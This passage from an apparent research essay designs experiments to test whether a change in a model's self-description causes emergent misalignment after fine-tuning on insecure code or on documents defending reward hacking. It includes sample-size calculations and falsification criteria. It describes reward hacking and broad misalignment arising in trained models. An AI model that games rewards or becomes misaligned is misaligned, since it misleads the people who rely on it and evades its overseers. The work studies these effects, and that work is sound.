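
Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 45%, slightly worse than chance. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may not reflect a special difficulty with self-knowledge. Still, it is a reason to ask the untrained copy what the author is like rather than what will happen to the copy itself. The proposed rating task is also harder, because Chen and colleagues' datasets differed in content, while here only the surrounding conversation would differ.

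In Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiment, the model trained on documents defending reward hacking rated hacks more favorably than the ordinary model did, whether the hacks were presented as its own output or another AI's. Yet learning to hack made it more misaligned. Jose and Stastny weren't testing self-perception theory, but a defender of the theory who had registered a prediction based on those ratings would have been wrong.

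They also found that documents could steer what a model learned when it had no existing association to overcome. A model that read that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to hack. A defender of self-perception theory could therefore argue that excuses work better for acts the model doesn't already associate with bad characters. To make this a prediction, the defender would have to measure the association before testing the excuses.

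The researchers should also collect ratings from an unrelated model. If those ratings predict the results as well as the untrained copy's do, the copy's ratings of the author provide no information specific to the model being trained.

### Tracking self-description and stopping it from changing

According to self-perception theory, the model's view of itself changes before emergent misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment appears late in training, after the model has learned the narrow task, so researchers have time to catch an earlier change in self-description. They would save the model at regular intervals and ask each saved version to rate its own harmfulness and answer the broad test questions.

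*Strangers to Themselves* emphasizes that models say many of the same things about themselves. Each version of the model should therefore rate a typical AI system as well as itself. If both ratings rise, the model may have learned something about AI in general rather than about itself.

Even if self-description clearly changes before behaviour during training, this could be because the self-rating is a more sensitive measure. Researchers could check this by applying 10% of the total weight change from a finished run to the original model, then 20%, and so on. If the self-rating starts to rise at 20% and misaligned answers at 40%, then scaling up a single fixed change produces the same order. Seeing that order during training would therefore be poor evidence that one change causes the other.

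Sampled answers can also miss misalignment when it is rare. Comparing the log-probabilities of fixed answers can reveal a change even when every sampled answer looks harmless. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measured how much fine-tuning increased the log-probability of a bad answer relative to a good one. It found a shift towards the bad answer in at least 49 of 50 pairs for each of its three models. One of those models had written the answers, so a new experiment should use answers from another source.

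The stronger test is to keep the model's self-description from changing. Researchers would mix the insecure code training data with examples in which the model accurately describes itself as it was before fine-tuning. A comparison group would get the same number of examples, with nearly the same wording, but describing another AI system. If a change in the model's view of itself causes the misalignment, the first group should become much less misaligned than the second, provided that both learn to write insecure code equally well. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* came closest to this design, but it used ordinary helpful chat as comparison data instead of descriptions of another system.

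The experiment needs a model whose self-description normally changes after training. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found that Qwen2.5-32B still chose the well-behaved description after training on insecure code, so there would be little change to prevent. Researchers could use risky financial advice instead, but a defender of the theory who recommends this concedes that it may not explain the insecure-code result in that model.

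### How many training runs

Two runs with the same data can end with different amounts of misalignment because of random differences in training. The unit of analysis must be the run, not the individual answer, because sampling more answers from one model doesn't show how misaligned the next model would be.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two conditions, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

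n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / δ²

For a 5-point difference this gives 15.7, or about 16 runs per condition. A correction for small samples adds roughly one more.

Testing the prediction that an excuse matters more for the model's own replies means comparing two differences. This involves four conditions instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a 5-point interaction (a 5-point gap between the two differences) takes about 32 runs per condition, or 128 in all.

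The full experiment with 16 conditions also needs only 128 runs, eight per condition. Each combination of two factors then has 32 runs, which is enough to test every pair of factors. Testing a single factor compares 64 runs with 64, enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 points. The experiment that swaps authors between two models needs only eight runs in each of its four conditions, because "own" and "other" each cover two conditions.

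Published studies are much smaller. Dubiński and colleagues mostly used three to six runs per condition, and Jose and Stastny used four or five. With five runs per condition and the same standard deviation, a difference would have to be about 10 points for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The true standard deviation may also be larger than 5, since Dubiński and colleagues' result for off-policy insecure code changed by 22 points between repeats. If it is 10, the requirements rise to about 63 runs per condition for a difference and 126 for an interaction, so a pilot should estimate the standard deviation first.

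The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure misalignment. Suppose an excuse reduces misalignment from 20% to 10% when the replies are the model's own, and from 10% to 5% when they aren't. In percentage points, the reduction is 5 points larger for the model's own replies, as self-perception theory predicts. But the excuse halves misalignment in both cases, and the reductions in log-odds are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.75. Any account in which authorship and excuses each multiply the amount of misalignment would predict this pattern. A defender of the theory should therefore have to predict beforehand that the interaction will also appear in log-odds, and then find it there.

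Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a set margin. Its margin was 3 points, which is fairly wide given that the misalignment to be prevented was only about 7%. If the true difference is zero and the standard deviation is 5 points, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 18 runs per condition for a margin of 5 points and about 48 for a margin of 3 points.

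### When a defender should give up the theory

Either of two results should make a defender abandon self-perception theory as an explanation separate from the persona account. One is an equivalence test showing that the model's own replies cause less than 5 points more misalignment than another model's replies. The other is that at least four fifths of the usual misalignment remains when researchers successfully keep the model's self-description from changing. A defender could still believe that training changes the Assistant's character, but that claim is already part of the persona account.

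A third result would count against both accounts. If choice, excuse and visible intent each make less than 5 points of difference, even though the untrained copy rated the authors very differently, then fine-tuning isn't following the inference that either account relies on.

These rules work only if both sides close off the usual escapes before training:

| Possible escape | What the researchers settle beforehand |
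|---|---|
| The model's inner cues were too strong | The experiment counts only if misalignment reaches 20% when the assistant is free to choose, has no excuse, has seen the relevant warning and supposedly wrote the reply itself |
| The excuse was too weak, or the model didn't understand it | The untrained copy's ratings must differ by at least 30 points between the conditions |
| The model didn't treat the replies as its own | The untrained copy must identify the stated author correctly at least 90% of the time and recognize its own replies more often than chance |
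| The training process excused the behaviour | Training is the same in every condition, so nobody can use it to explain a missing difference |
| The character changed in some other domain | The researchers publish the full list of test questions |
| The self-rating missed the real change | The defender chooses the measures of self-description |

A defender could reasonably ask for different thresholds before the experiment. Some procedural reasons for discounting a result should also remain valid. For instance, the researchers should exclude a run if the model fails to learn the insecure code, but they should decide that before they see the model's answers to the broad questions.
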